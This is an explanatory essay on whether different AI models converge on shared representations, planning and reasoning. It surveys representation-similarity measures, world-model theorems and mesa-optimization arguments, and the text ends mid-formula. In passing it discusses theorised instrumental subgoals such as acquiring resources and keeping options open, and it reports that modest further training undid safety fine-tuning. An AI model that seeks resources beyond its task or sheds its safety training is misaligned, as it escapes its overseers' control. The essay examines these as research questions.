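# Whether AI models converge on the same learned reasoning and planning

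## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training process sets. Developers choose the network's layout (its architecture), the training data and the training method. They do not specify how the network should arrive at an answer, and mostly they do not know how it does.

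The convergence claim is that models with different origins come to work alike. On this view, capable models learn reasoning, planning and instrumental subgoals (things worth having for many different purposes, such as spare resources or open options) whoever builds them, because so many tasks reward them. The rival view is that each is a product of particular data, architectures and training methods, and that changing these would produce a model without it. If the convergence claim is true, researchers who study the inner workings of one model also learn something about later ones, including models that nobody has built yet; otherwise, they have to study each new model from scratch.

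### Three claims under one name

"Convergence" can mean three things, and people conflate them. Representational convergence means that different models encode the same inputs in similar ways. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes something about its input or upcoming output. Algorithmic convergence means that different models perform the same computation on what they encode. Behavioural convergence means that different models do the same things in the same situations.

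Much of the recent debate concerns representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lays out the continuing dispute over whether the similarity goes beyond near neighbours. Even if the hypothesis is right, it would not follow that the models compute alike. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. They found that two networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with dissimilar representations. However, they found that networks must use task-specific representations if they are to keep working when noise disturbs their weights.

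Matching behaviour isn't reliable evidence of matching computation either. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that many settings of the weights usually fit the training data equally well, and that some of them solve the problem in quite different ways, with differences that show up only on unfamiliar inputs.

Models can also share an algorithm while their representations differ. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call recurring computations "weak universality" and recurring representations "strong universality". They judge the weak version better supported. The evidence for the strong version rests mostly on similarity scores that recent work has found fragile.

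### How a network works, and how researchers look inside

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second part, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms what is now at each position. Each part adds its result to the list it received. Leaving out some rescaling, the list that leaves layer *l* is

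h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + m(*l*),

where a(*l*) is the contribution of attention and m(*l*) that of the perceptron. These lists are the network's internal activity. Because each layer adds to a running sum, researchers can remove one contribution and observe what changes. After the last layer the network converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token, one token is chosen and appended, and the process starts again.

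Training comes in stages, and each stage optimises something different. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning usually makes the same kind of adjustment on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards answers that score well. The score may reflect human preferences, or it may come from a program that checks the answer, as it can in mathematics and coding (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Training with verifiable rewards usually produces reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the model's own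 actions help determine the data it learns from, so small early differences between two models may grow.

None of these objectives refers to planning or resources. They score a network's outputs, and training determines how the network produces them, so finding out how requires examining the network's internals.

The simplest tool for looking inside a network is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from the network's activity. A feature is a direction in that activity that represents one recognisable concept, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that produce one behaviour. Barez and colleagues give a well-studied example of a circuit, in which the network has to continue the sequence A B C A B with C. One attention component records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C is marked with B. At the final B, a second component attends to the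 position with that mark and promotes the token there, C, as the next token.

Researchers test whether a feature or circuit matters by deleting, replacing or adding to some of the model's activity and observing whether the output changes. This is called a causal intervention. One example is adding a steering vector, a direction that pushes behaviour towards a chosen outcome.

### Definitions that a test can fail

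Reasoning, planning and subgoals are everyday words, and in their everyday sense almost any competent output would qualify. Tests need something narrower.

Reasoning can mean producing intermediate results that the answer depends on, whether the model writes them in its chain of thought or holds them only in its internal activity. For example, a model that uses reasoning to work out how many legs three spiders have would first produce the intermediate result "eight", the number of legs on one spider. If researchers replace that eight with a six, the model should answer 18. If it still answers 24, its answer probably didn't depend on the eight.

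*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning, which is planning that happens in a model's internal activity without a written plan. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept (forward planning). The same representation must also shape the steps in between so that they lead up to that word or concept (backward planning). Writing "an" before "accountant" is a small example, because the article depends on a noun the model has not yet written.

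Two examples from Hanna and Ameisen show why both conditions matter. The first is a model that does nothing but count 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its outputs far ahead, yet counting by rote needs no plan. The second is a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may well represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would have come next whatever the capital was, so the representation did not shape the words leading up to "Austin". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a different formal definition, which requires an internal feature to encode a later word and influence it. The Texas case could meet that definition and fail Hanna and Ameisen's, so when two studies disagree about how often models plan, their definitions are the first thing to compare.

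An instrumental subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps with many different final goals. The hard word there is "because". Picture a delivery robot that charges its battery before long trips of every kind and skips charging when the address is next door. Its charging depends on usefulness, so it passes. A robot that charges before every trip has a habit. So does one that charges only before the particular trips on which its trainers rewarded charging. A test therefore has to vary the final goal, and has to include cases where the subgoal is useless. (The prediction that capable agents will share such subgoals goes by the name of instrumental convergence.)

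### The order of evidence

When a study reports that a model plans, represents danger, or seeks resources, how much it supports the convergence claim depends on how far its evidence goes along the following order.

1. A probe can decode the information. This establishes that the information is present, and nothing about its use. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes on one model's activity to predict whether its answer would be correct, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, only about three points better than always guessing the commoner outcome.

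2. The network uses the information. Usama and Chang deleted the activity that their probes relied on, and between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers changed, depending on the protocol. The information was there, faintly, and did very little. A null result of this sort needs some care, since networks often hold the same information in several places, and Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not prove the deleted copy was unused.

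3. Other models use the same mechanism. Only at this point does the evidence concern convergence at all. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) searched several models for the place where a planned word exerts its influence, and found only one, Gemma-3-27B, in which that influence moved to the line break. A mechanism can also match in part. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of program code and found that the same concepts had circuits in both, while the depth of those circuits and the way they built up across layers differed. With two models nobody can tell which difference in training was responsible.

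4. The mechanism decides behaviour. A part can be in use and still settle little. When Hanna and Ameisen deleted the features for a planned noun, models got worse at writing "an" but hardly worse at writing "a", which is the commoner article and the one a model would write by default. Whoever wants to forecast behaviour needs to know in which situations the mechanism tips the outcome.

5. It survives further training. Released models have been through several stages, and their developers or users may add more. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work in which modest further training undid the safety behaviour that fine-tuning had put in, and they take this as a sign that the earlier change was shallow. A regularity that vanishes after the next round of training is a poor basis for predictions about future models.

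Models can behave alike without sharing the same internal mechanism. For example, two models may both acquire resources for unrelated internal reasons. We can still base a forecast on their observed behaviour, but we have less reason to trust it in untested situations than if they shared a mechanism.

### Two networks and a small underground map

An invented example shows how the tests work together. An underground line forms a ring of five stations, in this order: Harbour, Market, Castle, Mill and Park. Two networks learn to give the shortest route between any two stations. Some training questions include a notice that Park or Mill is closed, but none include a notice that Market is closed.

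One network memorises every question with its answer. The other stores the five links and searches outward from the starting station until it reaches the destination, applying any notice that comes with the question. Both give the same correct route for every training question.

| Test | Memorising network | Searching network |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from training | All correct | All correct |
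| Probe for the next station | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete the Market–Castle link internally | No shared link to delete; removing one stored answer spoils one route | Six of the twenty ordinary routes change to the long way round |
| Harbour to Castle with Market closed | Harbour, Market, Castle | Harbour, Park, Mill, Castle |

The probe can't distinguish the two networks, because each must represent the next station in its activity before writing it, whether it searched for the route or memorised it. Deleting the link does distinguish them. The searching network uses one stored link for every route that crosses it (Harbour to Castle, Market to Castle and Market to Mill, in both directions), so deleting that link affects all six journeys. The memorising network has a separate entry for each journey, so damaging one doesn't affect the other five.

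Closing Market can distinguish a network that memorised routes from one that searches, without anyone inspecting its internals, but only if the tester asks for the route from Harbour to Castle or its reverse. The other ten of the twelve journeys among the remaining four stations never went through Market, so a memorising network would score 83% on all twelve, which might look like a good result. The test also depends on what the network saw in training, since a network that had seen Market closed could have memorised the detour too. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because on a larger map a network that searches only a few stops ahead would also fail on a long detour.

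In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time, and a probe could identify the current intersection from the model's internal activity in 91% of cases. When the researchers forced random detours on 1% of turns, only 69% of routes were valid. When two journeys reached the same intersection with the same destination, the model usually did not permit the same continuations for both.

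The training data made a large difference to how well the models handled detours. Two models had the same architecture and size and were both trained on routes through Manhattan, but one learned from nearly shortest routes and the other from a larger set of random walks. When adversarial detours replaced 10% of turns, 4% of the first model's routes were still valid, compared with all of the second model's.

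Real networks also fall between the two invented ones. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), transformers memorised the individual connections of a graph and could then find some paths that had not been in training. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a transformer that received a local map with each question but still seemed to use connections it had memorised from the full graph, even when the local map lacked them. There may be no single answer to whether a given model memorised or searched.

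### What could make models agree

If two networks from different companies both search for routes and agree on every one, the ring itself may be the reason. It has five stations, so each pair has exactly one shortest route, which any competent network must find. On a ring with six stations, opposite stations have two equally short routes. If both networks always go clockwise between them, the railway does not explain the agreement. Perhaps both learned from the same guidebook, or share a design that favours the first station listed, or one of them trained on the other's answers.

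Models may converge because of the structure of the world, or because of shared text, shared architecture or copying. Only the first explanation supports the broad claim that any capable model would learn the same reasoning and planning. Agreement on arbitrary choices and mistakes points to a common source.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same repeating patterns, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, in how every language model examined represents numbers. The patterns also appear in a bare count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved, and they survived when the researchers replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random at the usual frequencies. Shared text is therefore enough to produce the patterns, even if the models have not all discovered the same thing about arithmetic. The patterns also did not guarantee that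 a simple probe could read off a number's remainder after division by 10. The probe could do this for a transformer but not for an older type of network trained on the same text.

Architecture can also produce agreement. Usama and Chang found that untrained networks with random weights scored as more similar to one another than trained networks did. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that related designs predicted similarity better than a shared developer or data source did, but only on one of two measures. It leaves open whether the remaining similarity comes from the world or from common training data. *Representation biases* (2025) raises the possibility that models agree mainly on the features that are easiest to learn, which can dominate a comparison without mattering much to what the models compute.

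Copying is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. Developers can train one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher), and the student may pick up the teacher's habits of reasoning along with its answers. Because the two are not independent, their agreement counts as one observation, however many tests they both pass. The clean way to separate the explanations is to train networks from scratch and vary one factor at a time, as Fu and colleagues did with models of about 300 million parameters. Outsiders cannot do this with the largest commercial models, and they seldom know enough about the training data to say which models have learned from which.

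## Reasons to expect convergence and reasons to doubt it

Outsiders can seldom run that experiment on large models, so this debate relies heavily on theory. Some theoretical arguments concern concepts and others concern planning, and an argument that works for concepts may be irrelevant to planning.

### Concepts that the world supplies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which starts from the observation that most details of an object never affect anything far away. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, a self-described speculative post that builds on his idea, uses the example of a door across the room. The jostling of the door's atoms averages out before it can reach you. Information about whether the door is open, its shape and its material does reach you, because huge numbers of its atoms carry the same information. A natural abstraction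 is a summary that keeps the information that reaches distant objects and drops the rest. The usual example is temperature, a single number that summarizes the motion of all the molecules in a gas.

The hypothesis combines claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that a short summary of a system is enough for most predictions about things far from it. The second is that very different learners will settle on the same summaries. People who hope to interpret a network's internals usually add a third claim, that these will be the summaries humans already use.

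Physics supports the claim about the world well, but the claim about learners doesn't follow, because the same thing may have several good summaries. For example, traditional Pacific navigators judged their progress by picturing a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists had the same kind of brain and were thinking about the same ocean, but they were used to charts drawn from above and had great difficulty understanding the method.

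### Hard tasks leave few solutions

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons why networks should come to represent things in similar ways. Every additional task rules out some representations that were good enough for the earlier tasks, so a network good at many tasks has few options left. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one, whereas small networks each learn a different approximation. Finally, training tends to favour simple solutions, even though a large network could express many needlessly complicated ones.

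A task may not have a single best solution for models to converge on. On the six-station ring, for example, two perfect networks could give different routes. A preference for simplicity may not help either, because the simplest fit to narrow training data can be a shortcut that fails on other data.

Huh and colleagues also described an idealised world in which convergence does follow. The world is a series of events, and each event produces a picture and a caption. One network learns from the pictures and another from the captions. Each learns to score the similarity of two observations *a* and *b*, up to a constant, as

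log [ P(*a* given *b*) / P(*a*) ],

which is high when *a* and *b* turn up close together more often than chance. If each event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either, then the captions occur together exactly as often as the corresponding pictures do. Both networks therefore end up with the same similarities.

Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues cite a total solar eclipse, which no caption fully conveys, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. They concede that researchers' shared tastes and hardware may account for some of the agreement among real models. They also acknowledge that their measure of agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus about what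 the representations are converging to, and that similarity depends on both the models and the inputs used to compare them.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had made the point about hard tasks in a 2024 paper, where they called it the contravariance principle. They argued that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two of them are likely to be more alike. They wanted to explain why networks trained to recognise images resemble the visual areas of the brain. Their principle applies to networks that solve the same task, whereas Huh and colleagues compare networks that learned different tasks in the same world.

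Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the principle into theorems. They call two layers weakly aligned if some combination of stretching, rotating and shifting turns one network's activity into the other's. Strong alignment is far more demanding, since individual units must match one to one, apart from a change of scale. In a common type of network each unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, which puts a kink in its response. Stretching and rotating can't remove a kink. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the kinks, the kinks must therefore come from matching units. The share of a layer's units that match is at least

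*m* / *d*,

where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number of kinked units with which any network of that general design could do the task to the required accuracy. For a layer of 1,000 units, a task that needs 900 of them guarantees a 90% match, and a task that needs 50 guarantees only 5%. Yamins and Nayebi also proved that weak alignment at the last layer spreads backwards through the earlier ones, provided that the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer has redundant units.

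Nobody knows how close large models come to being minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that *m*/*d* is probably not tiny, since making models larger keeps improving them, but they say it has yet to be measured. Their backward-spreading result also does not apply to certain exceptional settings of the weights. Random weights would almost never have one of these settings, but trained weights are not random. The theorems also do not explain why two networks should agree at the last layer on inputs unlike those in the comparison. For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi expect matching parts inside the attention and perceptron components, but not in the running sum that passes between layers, so comparing that sum unit by unit could miss a real match.

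### When search pays

The best-known argument that training will produce planners comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training can build answers into a network, or it can build in a procedure that searches for an answer when one is needed. Suppose that there are *N* kinds of situation and that each calls for a completely different way of acting. Call the total effort of training *P*, the effort that the network's own search contributes each time it runs *x*, and the training effort needed to create that search *f*(*x*). Each situation then benefits from

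(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

The first term shrinks as the number of situations grows, because training has to spread its effort over all of them, but the second doesn't. Suppose *P* = 1,000 and a search contributes 5 but uses 400 of *P* to create. With 10 kinds of situation, built-in answers alone give each one 100, and building the search lowers that to 65. With 1,000 kinds, built-in answers alone give each one 1, and building the search raises that to 5.6. The search becomes worthwhile once *N* exceeds *f*(*x*)/*x*, which is 80 here.

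*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* extends the argument, starting from a network that learned to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. Researchers found recognisable concepts, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws, in only one of the network's layers, the one that picked out the objects in a level. The game randomised the positions of objects but never changed its rules, and the researchers found nothing they could interpret in the layers that would have dealt with the rules. The post then considers a network playing a thousand games with different rules. It could store a set of tricks for each game, but a single procedure for winning under whatever rules apply would be more compact. The post concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will search for ways to reach a goal.

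That conclusion depends on the situations having little in common. If a trick from one game also works in fifty others, training doesn't have to divide its effort by *N*, and built-in answers stay competitive for much longer. A network with 50 tricks that it can apply in any sequence of three already has 125,000 combinations, most of which it need never have practised. The formula also leaves out the cost of running the search. (Steve Omohundro and Alex Turner have made separate arguments, about agents that already pursue goals, that most goals favour acquiring resources and keeping options open.)

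### What a competent agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the more modest claim that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model is an estimate of how likely each action, in each state, is to lead to each possible next state.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must see the state it is in. The agent must always act the same way given the same goal and history. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

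The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot is about to try a door handle that sometimes sticks. Before the first try, it must press either a red button, which means it succeeds if the handle works at most *k* times in 100 tries, or a blue button, which means it succeeds if the handle works more than *k* times. If the handle works 70% of the time, a competent robot will press blue when *k* is small and red when *k* is large, switching at around 70. An observer can therefore work out how reliable the handle is from the robot's choices, without looking inside the robot.

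For a true probability *P*, the error of the estimate recovered in this way is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

With *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.22 for goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with 101. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore have better models, but agents that pursue only one-step goals need no model. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for every one-step goal and whose choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

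The method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Two later papers removed some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumed only that agents perform well on average. He also proved that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests must have matching memories, apart from relabelling, if neither memory keeps distinctions the tests don't require. This result doesn't cover agents that remember more than they need.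 Nayebi also points out that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but they say plainly that they did not prove the agent uses it to plan. An agent could instead rely on a table of stored answers. By Nayebi's count, the number of either-or goals the proof needs is roughly *n* times the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which comes to 100,000 for the 20-state environment with *n* = 50. An agent could succeed at all of them by storing one opening move for each goal, together with 400 directions for getting from any state to any other. An observer could recover the whole environment from this agent's choices, although the agent never looks ahead. The theorem is therefore closer to a successful probe than to evidence of planning. It does give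 some support to convergence, since two agents that are competent in the same environment must both carry the same information about it, however differently they store and use it.

### Convergence that depends on circumstances

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post, accepts that learners often arrive at the same concepts but disputes the usual explanation, using an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, because squid have no backbone. The similarity between sharks and dolphins therefore depends on the backbone they happen to share.

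The post treats compression as the most general pressure on learners. An apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few numbers for its position and motion are often enough to predict where it will go. Such summaries should be useful to any learner with limited resources, so according to the post, aliens should have arithmetic and some notion of a solid object. Aliens of about our size might also share our idea of a container, but they would learn the concepts of chairs and money only by studying us. Language models are trained on human writing, so their grasp of chairs and money is poor evidence about learners in general.

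The main example comes from vision. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier confident that an apple is a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answer to stay consistent across them. The resulting networks were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and gave it spikes. The post takes this as evidence that human-like concepts depend on a particular constraint in the architecture. (Its author's larger worry is that a model's concept of goodness might match ours only as superficially as the first classifier's concept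 of an apple does.)

The experiment can also be read as support for natural abstractions, given richer data. Any animal that moves around sees the same object at many sizes, so most learners in the real world may need consistency across scales, though a model trained on single-resolution photographs does not.

One commenter made a similar but more general objection. They argued that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to save time and memory. Every learner faces these pressures, so it wasn't clear to them how the two hypotheses differ. They granted that if convergence requires more shared pressures than these, the natural abstraction hypothesis is no longer strong enough to be interesting. Another commenter suggested that convergence depends on the environment. AIs trained on chess would share many concepts, but a strategy game such as Age of Empires can be broken into concepts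 in many ways, so what an AI learned would depend more on the order in which it learned things.

Others debated whether the world contains natural groupings. Colours that are close together on one standard scale can be far apart on another, so a cluster may exist only relative to a way of measuring. A defender of natural abstractions replied with an example of dots drawn from two sources and then warped until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the dots still includes two sources, whatever scale one uses.

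The convergent abstraction hypothesis is easy to defend after the fact, because its supporters can attribute any agreement between models to shared pressures and any disagreement to different circumstances. To test it, they would have to predict which changes in architecture or training will break the agreement.

### Habits, shortcuts and limited computation

Planning may also be a bundle of separately learned habits rather than a single ability. A model might prepare rhymes because that helped in verse and order the steps of a proof because that helped in mathematics, and the two habits might have nothing in common. Training strengthens whatever worked in a given situation and doesn't directly reward a model for replacing several habits with one general method. The CoinRun network fits this view well. A model that succeeds under rules it has never encountered is harder to explain this way,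 unless the new problem breaks down into old ones.

A related problem is that models can learn shortcuts. If a simple rule gets the same training score as a general method, the score doesn't favor the general method. Nayebi had to exclude a case of this kind from his theorems, in which nearly all bets come out the same way and an agent can do well by always betting that way, without a model of anything. Huh and colleagues concede that special-purpose systems may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality, and they limit their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. Broad training weakens this objection because it gives each simple rule more chances to fail, but even a vast body of text contains few examples of some situations.

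Searching also takes computation, and a transformer has a fixed amount for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. If it has 60 layers, it can carry out at most 60 rounds of computation, one after another, between reading the text and choosing the next token. A chess player who considers 30 possible moves at each turn and looks four turns ahead faces 810,000 sequences. A network can examine many possibilities in parallel, but only up to a limit. This is a good reason to doubt that language models search deeply while choosing a single token. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that they make short plans, such as settling on a rhyme before writing the line. It is also much weaker when the model writes a chain of thought, because the model gets another 60 rounds for every token it writes.

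### What each view predicts

These views predict different results for the tests that researchers have tried.

| Test | Agreement comes from the world | Agreement comes from shared circumstances | Planning is a bundle of habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare representations | Similarity grows with ability, even across architectures and kinds of data | Similarity falls when architecture or training changes, or on unusual inputs | Similarity is a poor guide to how models plan |
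| Change the same internal computation in several models | The effects match across model families | The effects match mainly within a family | Each change affects a narrow set of situations |
| Look for plans in game-playing networks | Networks of many designs plan, including in unfamiliar positions | Only some designs or training methods produce planning | Play gets worse when familiar patterns are missing |
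| Look for plans in language models | Planning appears in every family as models become more capable | Equally capable families differ | Planning for rhymes does not carry over to other tasks |
| Trace reasoning to its training stage | Different training recipes lead to the same methods | The methods change with the recipe | Further training adds or strengthens particular routines |
| Test for instrumental subgoals | Agents pursue them under new goals and drop them when they are useless | Whether agents do so depends on how they were trained | Agents pursue them where training rewarded them, useful or not |

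The limit on computation implies that plans held in a model's internal activity should be short, and that writing out the reasoning should help most on problems with many interdependent steps. This prediction is compatible with any column of the table. The world-model theorem predicts less than its title might suggest. Finding a highly capable agent with no trace of planning inside it would not contradict the theorem. But if an agent succeeded at long and varied goals while its choices implied badly wrong probabilities, the theorem's assumptions would not fit that agent or its environment.

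## How to measure whether two models represent things alike

Two networks rarely have the same number of units, and the seventh unit in one doesn't correspond to the seventh in the other. Researchers therefore compare which inputs each network treats as similar and which as different, rather than comparing internal activity unit by unit. For example, if one network responds similarly to photos of a cat and a dog but quite differently to a photo of a van, they check whether the other network does the same.

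### From internal activity to a score

1. Choose the inputs. Two language models can read the same sentences, but a vision model and a language model need pairs, such as a photograph and its caption. The choice can decide the result. If half the inputs are recipes and half are tax forms, any two networks that can tell recipes from tax forms will look alike.
2. Choose the layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of the other, so researchers often compare every layer with every layer and report the best match. With text they also have to choose a position. Huh and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a caption, because the last token alone showed no strong agreement.
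3. Compute a similarity score.
4. Subtract a null baseline, the score that the same procedure gives to networks that are unrelated or untrained.

A common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Put one network's activity in a table *X*, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average from its entries. Do the same for the other network to get *Y*. Then

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

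where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the units of one network vary together with the units of the other, and the bottom scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. If each network had a single unit, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the two. Rotating a network's activity or multiplying all of it by a constant doesn't change the score.

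Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in two networks, regardless of how close those neighbours are. For each input, it lists the *k* other inputs with the closest activity in each network, then divides the number that appear on both lists by *k*. The score is the average over all inputs.

The two measures can disagree badly. Here are two invented networks with one unit each, and that unit's activity for six words.

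| | Cat | Dog | Car | Van | Oak | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so with *k* = 1 the overlap is a perfect 1. CKA is only 0.25, because network A has the vehicles in the middle and network B has the animals there.

### How much agreement comes from chance

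Suppose two unrelated networks process 1,000 inputs and *k* is 10. Each of an input's 10 nearest neighbours in the first network has a 10 in 999 chance of being on the second network's list. The lists share about 0.1 neighbours on average, an overlap of 1%. In general, the overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* inputs, however large the networks are.

CKA has no such fixed baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the baseline rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. For random activity that varies equally in all directions, two unrelated networks with *d* units each, compared on *n* inputs, score roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for networks with 128 units and 0.80 for those with 4,096. Real activity varies more in some directions than in others, which lowers these figures,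 but wider networks still tend to score as more alike than they are.

Depth adds a second bias. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 16. Since more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, the two biases together could produce a convincing graph of convergence even when there is none.

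Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its activity for a caption about a frog ends up paired with the other network's activity for a photo of a bridge. They then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what chance can produce. If chance exceeds some threshold *t* only 5% of the time, the calibrated version of a raw score *s* is

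(*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*),

or zero if *s* is below *t*. A raw CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 would shrink to 0.09. A raw overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would barely move, to 0.14.

### Vision models and language models

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis began with two sets of measurements by Huh and colleagues. In the first, they compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and found that models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks shared more neighbours. This result is less impressive than it sounds because 49 of the models were small networks of a single design that differed mainly in their training pictures. Some of those pictures were synthetic, and the weak models were often just the ones trained on unusual data.

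The second set is more surprising, because it compared vision models with language models that had learned from text alone. Using 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions and *k* = 10, Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The highest overlap, 0.16, means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give 0.1 of a neighbour. That is far too much to be an accident, though still far from a common representation. More detailed captions raised the overlap, as one would expect if the agreement came from what the pictures show.

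The trend was weaker on other measures. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed very little of it, and using longer lists of neighbours also weakened it. Their defence was that it may not matter exactly how dissimilar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA rose with language ability, with a correlation of 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Calibration therefore removed most of the global trend, but not all of it. A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no agreement after calibration. The models place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues call this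 weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Even the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the set of captioned images from 1,024 to a million and found that the link between overlap and language ability weakened. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a suspension bridge may just be other large structures. A million images contain many suspension bridges, so two models share neighbours only if they represent much finer differences alike. Some of the original agreement may therefore have reflected broad categories.

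### Shared links without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To get a global measure that ignores distances, the paper joins all the inputs into a single tree for each network, with the shortest possible total link length, and counts the links that two networks' trees share.

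In the invented example, network A's tree runs cat–dog–car–van–oak–elm and network B's runs car–van–cat–dog–oak–elm. They share three links out of five.

For all 204 pairs of real models, the trees shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally rose with model size. You and colleagues concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle*, published the following month, argued in response that the overlap mostly reflects agreement about each input's nearest neighbour. The shortest tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in the example these are the only three links that A and B share. They differ on both links between categories. The real models also shared more of the other links than chance predicts, but that overlap had no established trend with size, so the case for global convergence is weak on present evidence.

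You and colleagues' results on distances hold up better. They gave each shared link a weight,

exp(−|log(*a*/*b*)| / τ),

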